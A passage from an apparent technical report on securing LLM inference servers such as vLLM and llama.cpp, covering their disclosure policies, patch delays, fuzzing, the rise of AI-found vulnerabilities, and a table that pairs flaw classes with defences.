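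vLLM's developers leave the firewall, the proxy, the isolation of internal networks and the sandbox to operators. Some advice to operators is of limited use. For a denial-of-service flaw in vLLM's chat interface, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-9540* recommends restricting network access, which can't protect a public service from its own customers.

llama.cpp's policy promises less. Volunteers maintain the project "on a reasonable-effort basis" and ask researchers for at least 90 days before publication. They accept reports only with a working demonstration. The policy excludes denial of service in the server, its web interface and several experimental features. A change that the developers merged on January 11, 2026 had narrowed the project's definition of a vulnerability.

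Researchers have to report problems that the policy excludes as public issues, which is how the web interface flaw that Corona described became public. This gives operators and attackers the same early notice. The exclusions are understandable for volunteers with limited time, but operators who ignore the policy's warning about untrusted networks can't assume the developers will treat a crash as urgent.

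The speed of fixes varies widely, even within one project. llama.cpp's developers released a fix for November's critical flaw in the RPC server two days before its disclosure, according to Faisal. But Debian's *llama.cpp* (2026) records that the `n_discard` flaw had no fix when it became public in January. Cyera reported an integer overflow in July 2025, and the developers closed the report almost six months later without a fix. The flaw was still there in June 2026. Cyera eventually published its own patches for the five remaining flaws, and operators can apply them if they are willing to maintain a modified version.

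vLLM's developers also took months to fix the special-token crash that Ding and Xu reported. Attackers can be much faster, as the LMDeploy case showed. Operators therefore need some protection that works before a patch exists, such as a proxy that can block a field or path within minutes.

### Automated bug finding as help and hazard

vLLM changes so quickly that a single security review soon becomes outdated. vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* contains 584 changes from 270 contributors, 76 of them new to the project. Continuous fuzzing can test each new version automatically. Zhao and colleagues ran their fuzzer for eight hours on each of two engines, a modest amount of GPU time for a company that runs many servers.

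After a fuzzer reports a possible fault, someone still has to rule out rounding errors, find the cause and write a fix. The dispute over CVE-2026-7141 shows that this can take months. A fuzzer also tests only the features and combinations its developers included. Attackers can run the same tools, so operators benefit most when the project fixes faults soon after finding them.

Language models have made it easier to find vulnerabilities. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examined a decade of public records, including more than 300,000 CVEs. By October 2025, AI agents could find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities in real software without human help. Models that anyone can download later became about as good at finding and confirming them. The number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, and a growing share were of critical or high severity.

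More reports are useful only if developers can handle them. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), a message sent to a security mailing list in April, describes a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. llama.cpp's policy is now to reject reports written entirely by AI. This saves the volunteers time, but they may turn away a correct report of a serious flaw.

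Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time from report to fix, or from disclosure to attack. The second finding is reassuring, since many people expected AI to produce exploits much faster. But if the number of reports doubles and each fix takes as long as before, the number of known, unfixed flaws also doubles. For a project that takes three months to fix each flaw, an increase from ten to twenty valid reports a month raises the backlog from 30 to 60.

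AI could reduce the backlog by writing patches, but there is less evidence that it can fix flaws than that it can find them. Even human fixes are sometimes incomplete. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability, and vLLM's first fix for the embedding flaw was also incomplete. A patch from an AI agent needs at least as much testing as a human one, including a check for related errors elsewhere in the code.

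Lbath and colleagues also graded 15 proposed responses to AI-driven vulnerability research. Established secure design practices had the best support, while defences that rely on language models had the least measured evidence. This favours prioritising limits, safe parsers and isolation, which also protect against undiscovered flaws.

### Which defence fits which flaw

| Flaw class | First defence | If the first defence fails |
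|---|---|---|
| Requests that use up memory or processor time | Early size limits; a processor budget for each customer | Automatic restarts; spare servers |
| Malformed embeddings | Turn embeddings off; reject their fields at the proxy | Sandbox the server |
| Malicious media files | Turn off unused media types; update decoders | Decode in a separate, restricted process |
| Media addresses that lead to internal services | Permit only trusted domains and turn off redirects | Block the server's outbound connections |
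| Special tokens typed as text | Encode users' text separately; compare markers with files | Catch the error and reject only that request |
| Code hidden in files or internal messages | Use formats that contain only data; isolate internal ports | Run the server with few permissions in a virtual machine |
| Tool-call parsers that run text as code or stall on it | Parse output only as data; use patterns with predictable matching time | Parse in a restricted process; make injection harder |
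| Cached results that affect or reveal other customers' prompts | Use secret salts and SHA-256 | Give sensitive customers their own server |
| Faults caused by overlapping requests | Fuzz every new version with concurrent requests | Give sensitive customers their own server |
| Memory errors in GPU kernels | Limit prompt length; test kernels with memory checkers | Use a virtual machine; keep keys elsewhere |
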